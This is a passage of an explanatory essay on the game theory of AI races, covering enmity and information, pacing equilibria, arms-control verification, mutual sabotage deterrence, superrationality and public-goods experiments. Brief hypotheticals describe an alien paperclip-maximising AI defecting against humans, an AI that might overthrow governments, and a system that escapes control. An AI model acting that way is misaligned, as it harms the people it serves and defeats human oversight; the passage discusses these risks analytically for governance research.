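When luck plays a larger part in who wins, every group is more careful, because cutting corners improves its odds less. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, luck matters enough that two closely matched rivals no longer gain much by taking more risk than each other, and public knowledge helps by showing a weak team that it is too far behind for cutting corners to be worthwhile. But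 the danger grows if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, since part of the benefit of each group's caution then goes to its rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States, thinking it was behind, built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, accurately showed the United States that it was a close second, and the country hurried its own delayed satellite into orbit four months later. The paper has only one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so these cases show how the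 model could apply but don't test it.

Information can also help rivals keep an agreement, an effect that a model of a single decision leaves out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, also models a race in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can deploy the technology or wait, and a state that knows more can get the same performance with less danger. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model, but it can reverse the effect of a close race, making a level race safer than a lopsided one. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. The laggard then gambles on it because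 it expects to lose otherwise, whereas a laggard that catches up can compete with a safer version. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, by contrast, a level race is the most dangerous case.

A little enmity is enough to make a group gamble. Under the conditions Stafford and colleagues examine, the race is free of risk only if enmity, multiplied by the chance that deploying the cruder technology settles the contest, is no more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment. For example, if that chance is 50% and a cautious deployment has a 1% risk of disaster, enmity has to be 0.04 or lower.

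They also find that safety research can backfire when enmity is low. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, states avoid the most aggressive deployment if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but use it at every stage of the race if the chance is below about 17%. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the most aggressive deployment already, so making it safer is more likely to help.

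Companies may race even when their values don't conflict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. If this is right, reducing hostility between AI companies would not be enough to stop them racing.

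### The true prisoner's dilemma

Most people care at least a little about the other player in the textbook prisoner's dilemma. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the story of the two prisoners is misleading because it asks people to pretend to be completely selfish. Many people would rather both prisoners kept quiet than go free while their partner served three years. They prefer the outcome of mutual cooperation (R) to that of defecting against a cooperator (T), so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

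Players can escape the dilemma without valuing each other's payoffs as much as their own. Suppose that T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that each player adds a fraction w of the other's payoff to their own. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. In both cases, cooperating is better when w is above one half.

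To remove this sympathy, Yudkowsky imagined a case he called the true prisoner's dilemma. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. To get it, humans have to deal, just once, with an AI from another dimension that wants to turn the substance into paperclips and cares about nothing else.

| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
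| Humans defect | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If the AI cooperates, humans can save an extra billion people by defecting, but two fewer paperclips will be made. Most people would find it outrageous to let a billion people die for two paperclips, so they have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. The AI cares as little about lives as people do about paperclips, so it has the same reason to defect. But if both sides defect, they save a billion fewer people and make one fewer paperclip than if both had cooperated. Yudkowsky's point was that people who are proud of cooperating in the ordinary version may only be showing that they care about the other prisoner. He did not conclude that humans should defect.

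### Are human groups ever that far apart?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that humans have more to offer each other than the paperclip AI would offer them. In an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", he says that being nice includes giving some weight to what others want because they want it, even if it seems pointless. He imagines a law-abiding sect who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards, which is their own business by ordinary liberal standards.

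Carlsmith separates two fears about an AI with different values. One is that it will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their government. The other is that it will fill the future with things that aren't worth having. Liberal societies have strong rules against the first kind of behaviour, but it is much less clear that they object to the second.

A group's hostility toward a human rival should also depend less on what the rival believes than on what it would do to other people after winning. Almost all human groups want humans to survive, and many would leave the losers some room to live as they choose, so a rival's victory should rarely be as bad as extinction.

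Human enmity could still be very high in two ways. First, advanced AI could remove what usually protects people from groups they disagree with. Carlsmith suggests that, in Yudkowsky's picture of the world, only power and ethics make anyone respect a boundary. If one group had a decisive advantage, everyone else would have to rely on its ethics. A minority protected from a hostile government by courts, elections and foreign allies would have good reason to fear that government if it had an obedient superintelligence.

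Some human moral views cover how everything in the universe should be used. Carlsmith's example is a form of utilitarianism whose followers would, in theory and with enough power, turn all matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. A group with this goal would consider a happy and varied human future mostly a waste, and most other people would consider the future the group wants a catastrophe. These disagreements hardly matter while nobody can act on them, but they could matter a great deal to groups that expect to decide the whole future.

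### Does talk of a race raise enmity?

These models treat enmity as a fixed number, but in practice it may depend partly on how people describe the contest. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity has two sources. One is an existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. The other is how much the technology would change the balance of power. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take risks to build a new fighter jet first, because losing that race would do them little harm.

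Talk of an AI race can raise the second kind of enmity without changing anyone's opinion of the rival's values. When Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world", he was telling other governments that second place would be intolerable. Aschenbrenner's warning that a state could fall behind permanently implies the same. In the example with a lead of 0.2, if a group came to believe that second place was intolerable and its enmity rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the risk of disaster would triple from 20% to 60%.

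Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race creates risks, including corner-cutting on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that people who wrongly expect fast and certain progress will think the race is more decisive than it is and take unnecessary risks. Their example was media hype in 2023 about human-level AI, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought it was decades away. That example now looks weak because AI has improved so quickly since then, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

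Talk of a race could plausibly increase enmity, but there is little evidence that it does. The missile build-up shows that boasting can speed up an arms race, but the boasting worked by misleading the United States about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and the two countries were already enemies. Enmity could also lead to talk of a race, since governments that fear each other are more likely to say they are in one.

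Armstrong and colleagues think groups can reduce their enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging their projects or agreeing on common aims. But sharing technology also lets rivals see how close they are. With μ at 2, knowing each other's capabilities raises the risk from 33% to 42% for groups with an enmity of 1, but lowers it slightly for groups with an enmity of 0.25. In this model, secrecy is therefore safer for bitter enemies, but it also makes it harder for them to build the trust that could reduce their enmity.

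## What can sustain restraint when a defector may not be punishable?

Rivals who expect to meet again often keep their agreements, because a group that cheats gains something now but loses the others' cooperation later. Game theorists model this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice over and over. In a simple and harsh strategy called the grim trigger, a group holds back until the other side races, then races forever.

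With the payoffs from the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, the grim trigger works even for fairly impatient groups. Suppose each group now gets those payoffs once per period: 0.9 for racing alone (T), 0.8 if both hold back (R) and 0.42 if both race (P). Racing alone gains a group 0.1 in the first period and costs it 0.38 in every period after that. Let d be the weight a group puts on the next period compared with this one. Restraint holds if

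R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.1/0.48, or about 0.21. A group could care only a quarter as much about the next period as about this one and still do better by holding back.

But the threat of retaliation deters racing only if the rival can still carry it out. Suppose racing alone has a probability w of settling the contest permanently, after which the winner gets 0.9 in every period and the loser cannot respond. Restraint then holds only if d(1 − w) is at least 0.21. At d = 0.9, restraint fails once w exceeds about 0.77. Extra patience hardly helps, because a more patient group also cares more about a permanent victory. Even a group that cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would race if w were above 0.79.

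This is why a decisive lead undermines ordinary reciprocity. People who want to race because superintelligence would bring complete dominance assume that w is close to 1, so they have reason to doubt that the threat of retaliation would restrain anyone. The example is slightly too pessimistic because it lets the game continue after a disaster. If a disaster ended the game, players would have much more to fear from the race that follows a defection, and the limit on w at d = 0.9 would rise from 0.77 to about 0.86.

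Rivals might also be able to lower w by splitting one big decision into many small ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a process they call disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options, each doing so because it induces the other to continue. Each player has to prove that it has taken its step before the other takes the next, and the steps have to be arranged so that nobody ever gains by stopping. Such an arrangement isn't always possible, and computing whether it is possible is hard in general.

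Repeated play has other weaknesses. It usually allows a huge number of equilibria, including bad ones, so players still have to settle on one. Cooperation can also be brittle when there are many players. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a model of a social network in which news of a defection spreads and others punish the defector. As conditions in the model gradually worsen, the largest group that can keep cooperating drops suddenly from everyone to no one.

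### When the danger itself discourages racing

The repeated game treats each period as the same, but in a real AI race capabilities build up and so does the danger. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that can change speed at any moment. The model works as follows:

- **Speed:** each firm picks a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- **Safety:** a safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.
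- **Disaster:** while the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. It generally grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
- **Profit:** a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance equally.

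If both firms are at the threshold, they can race, or they can both develop at speed g and stay exactly as advanced as is safe, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. They summarise the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. Two cutoffs then determine what the firms can sustain.

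| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | pacing only |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. If both race, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this, a firm does better by racing than by pacing, even if the other firm follows. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival races regardless. By slowing down, the firm gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard only until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, even this temporary safety is worth the lost profit, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

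Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of 3. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Per unit of initial profit, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. But one firm can't move both to pacing by itself. If a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.340 instead of 0.345. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

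The middle region is a trust dilemma like the ones described earlier. The region below it is a Deadlock, since both firms would rather race than pace. Without secrecy, the model has no prisoner's dilemma for firms that start level at the threshold, because pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms prefer it to racing. The equilibrium doesn't require firms to punish past behaviour. In it, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, and a leader slows down if it expects the two to pace together afterwards.

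Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, but it still makes pacing easier because there is less to gain by going faster than safety allows. If the hazard above the threshold were a constant 0.9, raising the rate of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and of the two equilibria only pacing would remain. Patience and higher risk also favour pacing.

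The firms race even under the pacing strategy if capabilities start far above the threshold, because a pause would have to be long and the danger would continue until safety caught up. An agreement to pace would therefore be easier to reach before AI gets far ahead of safety.

### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival first sees the capability when it is deployed, so a firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it leads by (1 − g)L, and the rival can't close the gap by racing at the same maximum speed.

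If the hazard is too low to sustain pacing without a lag, it is also too low with one. If it is above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the lag. Between these two levels, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard and the example's other numbers, the paper's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. (One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.) With longer lags, the firms again face something like a prisoner's dilemma, where both would prefer pacing but neither can rely on it.

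Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. Knowing a rival's capability could increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a single decision, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it also lets a firm respond before its rival has much of a lead.

The model leaves out several things that matter for rival groups. It has only two firms, and safety research progresses at a fixed rate that neither can speed up. The firms mind a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the losses to everyone else would find pacing easier. They also think the results might apply to the United States and China, but those countries care about more than revenue.

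The closest thing to enmity in the model is β, the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits. With a constant hazard, raising β from 1 to 1.8 in the example reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the upper one at 1. Fiercer rivals can therefore sustain pacing at lower levels of risk, because the other's progress would offset much of what each gained in a race, but racing remains as stable as before. However, no lead in the model is ever final, so no firm has the reason to race that a group expecting to win permanently would have. The model therefore doesn't solve the problem posed by w.

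### Verification and conditional promises

A promise to hold back only if the rival does would remove both the temptation to race alone and the fear of holding back alone. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that computer programs can implement such promises if they can read each other's code. The simplest program cooperates only if the other is identical to it, so a single different line of code prevents cooperation. A more robust one cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two programs of this kind always end up cooperating, and neither owner can gain by submitting a different one.

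Governments and companies have no code that a rival can read, so they need some other way to check that a promise's conditions hold. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that checking can itself be the obstacle. In their model, one state might build up its arms, and another might respond with arms of its own or with war. A deal between them has to meet two requirements:

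- **Transparency:** the monitoring must be good enough at catching cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather use the information to attack or out-arm the state it is inspecting.

If the least monitoring that satisfies the first requirement is more than the second allows, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Even a state that could quickly gain a decisive weapon would gain nothing by breaking the deal, because its rival would notice at once and respond just as it would have without a deal. This partly answers the problem of a decisive lead, because nobody has to punish the winner. The rival only has to notice the attempt as early as it would in an open race. But in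 the model the rival also offers better terms in return for restraint, so the result depends on whether it can offer enough.

Historical cases suggest that transparency and security often conflict. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries were therefore unsure whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which states could count by spying. The arms races in these two cases and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's arming over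 two centuries.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a possible US-China agreement to declare any AI training run above a certain size. A large cluster of chips is easier to spot than a biological weapons laboratory, since it needs a lot of power, cooling and networking. But the same cluster might run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

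Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has historically succeeded under those conditions. That description fits a secret government project better than it fits companies that train their most capable models and run their products on the same chips.

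Better monitoring technology won't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that better tools for checking compliance can also make it easier to gain a military advantage. Daley thinks this could start a vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

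Daley's main technical proposal is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected and passed on. Chips might, for example, prove cryptographically how much training they had done without revealing the method. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in a few narrow tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Improved algorithms could also make a permitted training run as powerful as a forbidden one once was. Daley also accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, since a leader who expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to warn its rival.

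### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A group that couldn't punish a rival after it had won might still be able to stop it from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state bids aggressively to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it is finished. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. Each state holds back because it expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to race.

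Sabotage deters racing only if a thwarted racer ends up worse off than if it had held back. Suppose, as before, that racing alone is worth 0.9 and mutual restraint is worth 0.8. If sabotage returns both sides to mutual restraint, a group risks nothing by racing, because it gets at least 0.8 either way. If sabotage leaves the racer with 0.7, it must succeed at least half the time to deter racing. If sabotage sets off an open race worth 0.42, it needs to succeed only about 21% of the time, but the rivals must be willing to start that race.

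MAIM's supporters think something like it will happen anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The measures include communication between rivals, monitoring of each other's projects, and building data centres in remote areas, where an attack wouldn't kill civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats sabotage as a likely response to an American national project, but lists it among the ways such a project could fail and lead to war.

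Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but there is no obvious moment when AI development becomes a bid for dominance, outsiders have a limited view of it, and a state may not know who sabotaged its project. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, agrees with the basic picture of the rivalry but questions whether states could monitor the red lines and whether sabotage could prevent progress.

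Observation may be the most serious problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates it. Chips and data centres are visible, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also improves through better algorithms and hardware, and they find it hard to see how MAIM would stop those advances. A state that misjudges a rival's progress could lose by reacting too late or start a war by reacting to a false alarm.

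Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that covert sabotage and cyberattacks may become impractical if AI improves surveillance and computer security. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, MAIM requires each state to remain vulnerable to the other, so anything a state does to protect its data centres weakens the other's ability to deter it. MAIM is also of little use between competing companies in the same country, which can't lawfully attack each other's computers.

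### Cooperating because rivals think alike

The supports so far all depend on one group's choice affecting what another group does or gets in return. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a different reason to cooperate. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of Hofstadter's experiment in which 20 people each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each person who cooperates gives every other participant $2, while each defector gets $5.

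Defecting always pays $5 more, whatever the other 19 do. If everyone defects for that reason, each gets $5, but each would get $38 if everyone cooperated. Hofstadter argued that people who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same conclusion, so they are choosing between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting. He called this superrationality. He didn't think one person's choice caused the others', any more than one child's answer to a division problem causes another child to get the same answer.

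The argument also works when the others are not exact copies. In this game, cooperating is better if it leads a person to expect at least three more cooperators among the other 19. In the illustrative prisoner's dilemma, where holding back alone is worth 0.18, a group that followed this reasoning would hold back if it thought its rival had more than about a 65% chance of making the same choice.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is good reasoning. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their choice causes, so they should defect. Under evidential decision theory, they should also consider what that choice is evidence of, so cooperating can be rational. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% gave the evidential one. Oesterheld favours evidential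 decision theory, though he thinks several other theories also support superrationality.

Even if the reasoning is right, it probably has little to offer governments racing to build AI. Oesterheld says that the conditions for superrationality usually aren't met on Earth. People generally have better evidence about what others will do than their own choice provides. In one of his examples, a postal worker whose predictions are almost always right tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice then adds almost no evidence about the others, so the reason to cooperate disappears. Intelligence agencies play a somewhat similar role for governments. A government that has watched a rival build data centres for years learns very little about that rival from its own decision to pause.

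A group can avoid this problem by committing to cooperate before it learns what the others are doing, but its rivals would need to believe the commitment, or at least reason the same way about making one. The argument is stronger for software. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that programs are often copied, so different people might delegate to nearly identical AI agents. Two such agents would come much closer to meeting Hofstadter's conditions than two governments do. But they wouldn't necessarily cooperate, because some common learning methods produce agents that behave more as causal decision theory recommends.

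## Why would anyone free-ride on preventing their own extinction?

A group that makes advanced AI safer also protects its rivals, whether or not they helped. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, meaning that it reaches people who didn't contribute and that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others. Clean air and national defence are the usual examples. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it, because each bears the full burden of their own contribution but gets only a share of the benefit.

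A group can have reason to free-ride on preventing extinction even though it would die along with everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five groups and each values its own survival at 60. A unit of safety work uses resources that a group values at 1 and cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That reduction is worth only 0.6 to the group that does the work, so no group does it. But the reduction is worth 3 to the five groups combined.

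If every group pays for one unit, the risk falls by five points and each group gains 3 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 2. A group that stops paying while the other four continue gains 2.4. If no group pays, all gain 0, and a group that pays alone loses 0.4. In the notation used for two groups, T is 2.4, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −0.4, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

A group contributes if the value it places on survival, multiplied by the reduction in risk from its own contribution, is more than what it gives up. In this example, a group that valued survival above 100 would contribute even if no other group did. Olson called a set of people "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a good to provide it alone. The others then have even less reason to contribute, and he observed that small members tend to exploit large ones in this way.

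Higher stakes therefore reduce free-riding but don't end it. Suppose four groups each value survival at 60 and a fifth values it at 120, and each further unit of safety work cuts the risk by half as much as the one before. The next table compares how much safety work the fifth group would do alone with how much would be best for all five, first at these values and then with every value multiplied by ten.

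| Value of survival | The fifth group alone | Best for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 60 for four groups, 120 for the fifth | 1 unit, risk falls 1 point | 2 units, risk falls 1.5 points |
| 600 for four groups, 1,200 for the fifth | 4 units, risk falls 1.88 points | 6 units, risk falls 1.97 points |

Raising the stakes closes most of the gap in safety, but the other four groups still pay nothing. This is because once the fifth group has paid for four units, another unit would reduce the risk too little to be worth their money.

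The number of groups also matters. Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, credits Schelling with the point that as the number of members grows, each member benefits less from its own restraint but remains just as tempted to defect. Only a few companies and states can build the most advanced AI, which should make free-riding less of a problem than it is with climate change. Dasdan nonetheless rates the governance of transformative AI as far harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. That rating rests partly on the condition that each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust dilemma.

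### Adding up efforts, the best effort and the weakest link

The five-group example assumes that efforts add up, but some public goods work differently. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of a low-lying island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the whole island can flood if one family neglects its section. He contrasted this with several missile batteries defending a city against a single incoming warhead, where one hit is enough. The economist Scott Barrett used similar distinctions in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) to explain why some global problems are easier to solve than others.

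The last column of this table shows the protection everyone gets if three groups make efforts of 9, 6 and 2.

| What counts | Example | Closest match in AI | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | cutting greenhouse gas emissions | routine safety research | 17 |
| Best single effort | deflecting an asteroid | a breakthrough in controlling AI | 9 |
| Weakest link | eradicating smallpox | restraint | 2 |

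When only the best effort counts, one group willing to do the work is enough. The United States would probably deflect an asteroid by itself if it had to. The danger is that several able groups each wait for another to act, which is a version of Chicken. Safety research partly fits this description, because a method that one company discovers and publishes could protect everyone, but only if the other companies use it. If the method makes their systems slower or more expensive, each company must decide whether to use it anyway, and the careless ones determine how much danger remains.

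Restraint is closer to a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful group determines the outcome. If four groups hold back and a fifth builds an AI that escapes control, the caution of the four achieves little. This applies only to groups able to build a dangerous system, so a careless group that is far behind does no harm yet. But the number of capable groups grows as powerful AI becomes cheaper to build.

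When protection depends on the weakest link, the problem is trust rather than free-riding, since a group that shirks also loses its own protection. Suppose five groups cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points if they all contribute, and by nothing if even one refuses. If the others contribute, a group that values survival at 60 gains 3 by contributing 1, so it has no reason to cheat. But it should contribute only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that all four of the others will. If it thinks each of them is 75% likely to contribute, independently, the chance that they all will is only 32%, so it doesn't contribute. With a single partner and the same payoffs, 75% would be more than enough.

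Larger stakes help here too. If survival were worth 600, a 4% chance that the others would all contribute would be enough. But this example leaves out the main attraction of racing, which is the chance of winning.

### The most optimistic group decides

Restraint can also fail when nobody is trying to free-ride. In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a problem they called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Any one of them can act alone, so the decision falls to the most optimistic person. Because their judgements contain errors, that person is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

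Suppose an AI system is too dangerous to launch, and each group able to launch it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance of a launch is 10% with one group, 41% with five independent groups and 88% with 20, even though no group has become more reckless or less competent. Similarly, in the earlier example of two groups with different estimates of the risk, the more optimistic one was enough to start a race.

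Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended a "principle of conformity". If only one group thinks an action is safe, it should treat the others' doubts as evidence that it is mistaken, and should usually defer to them. For example, if the five groups launched the system only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to about 0.9%.

Those figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together. The curse would then be weaker, but a majority vote would also offer less protection. Deferring to others can also be a mistake, because a group that disagrees with the rest is sometimes right. And if any member can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, so useful actions may never happen.

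The principle is also much harder to apply between rivals. A company that thinks its system is safe may suspect that competitors who raise doubts are trying to slow it down.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

Economists and psychologists have tested whether the fear of a common disaster makes people contribute. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later studies use. Students played in groups of six, and each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept whatever money they had left. If it didn't, everyone lost that money with a probability they had known from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

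| Chance of losing everything | Kept per person if all give €20 | Expected if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10%, the groups had no good reason to meet the target, because doing nothing left their members better off on average. At 50%, members could expect the same amount either way. At 90%, they could expect five times as much from meeting the target as from doing nothing, but half of the groups still failed. The failed groups missed the target only narrowly, which suggests that their members were hoping others would make up the difference.

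Participants who faced a 10% risk were weighing €20 against the chance of losing up to €40. Most people value their lives at far more than twice what they would give up for some caution, so the result doesn't show that people would ignore a 10% risk of extinction.

*Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer version of the experiment, run in Spain with 286 people in 2018 and 293 new people in 2020. Each day for 28 days, participants got 100 points and joined a new group of six, which had to collect 300 points. The chance of losing everything after a failure was 90% for half of the experiment and 60% for the other half. Groups reached the target about 67% to 82% of the time at the higher risk and 31% to 62% at the lower one, depending on the year and on which risk came first. This matches the original finding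 that people contribute more when disaster is more likely, and the success rate at 90% risk was higher than in 2008.

Vriens and colleagues expected living through the Covid-19 pandemic to make people more cooperative, but the overall success rate was 62% before it and 63% during it. How much people gave depended more on what the rest of their group thought was right. In 2020, people gave an average of 31 points if most of their group gave less than 50 and thought that was acceptable. They gave 49 if most of the group thought everyone should give at least 50, even when most members weren't doing so. This suggests that a shared view of what each group owes could reduce free-riding, though people who play anonymously for points have less to lose by following such a view than a government would.

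### When nobody knows where the line is

In these two experiments, everyone knew exactly how much the group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but every member lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a pledge, neither of which was binding.

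In some groups, the target was 150 chips. In others, a spinning wheel set the target after the students had bought their chips, and until then they knew only that it would be between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the loss was exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

| Target | Loss | Average pledged per group | Average bought per group | Groups safe from the loss |
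|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when groups were uncertain about the target, but not when they were uncertain only about the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups with an unknown target, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. Each of the other four still had at least an 80% chance of suffering it, and all four did.

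The same calculation as in the five-group example explains this. If the target is 150 and each of the other nine students buys 15 chips, the last student's contribution is decisive. Buying 15 chips costs that student €6 and saves them €15, so free-riding would lose them money. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth cuts the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer, including the €0.05 that every chip pays, even though it is worth €2 to the whole group.

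The students were more generous than this reasoning predicts, since purely self-interested players would have bought nothing. But many bought only their ten cheap chips, and a group whose members all did that had 100 chips and no protection. When the target was known, 98% of the students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was unknown, most bought fewer than they had pledged.

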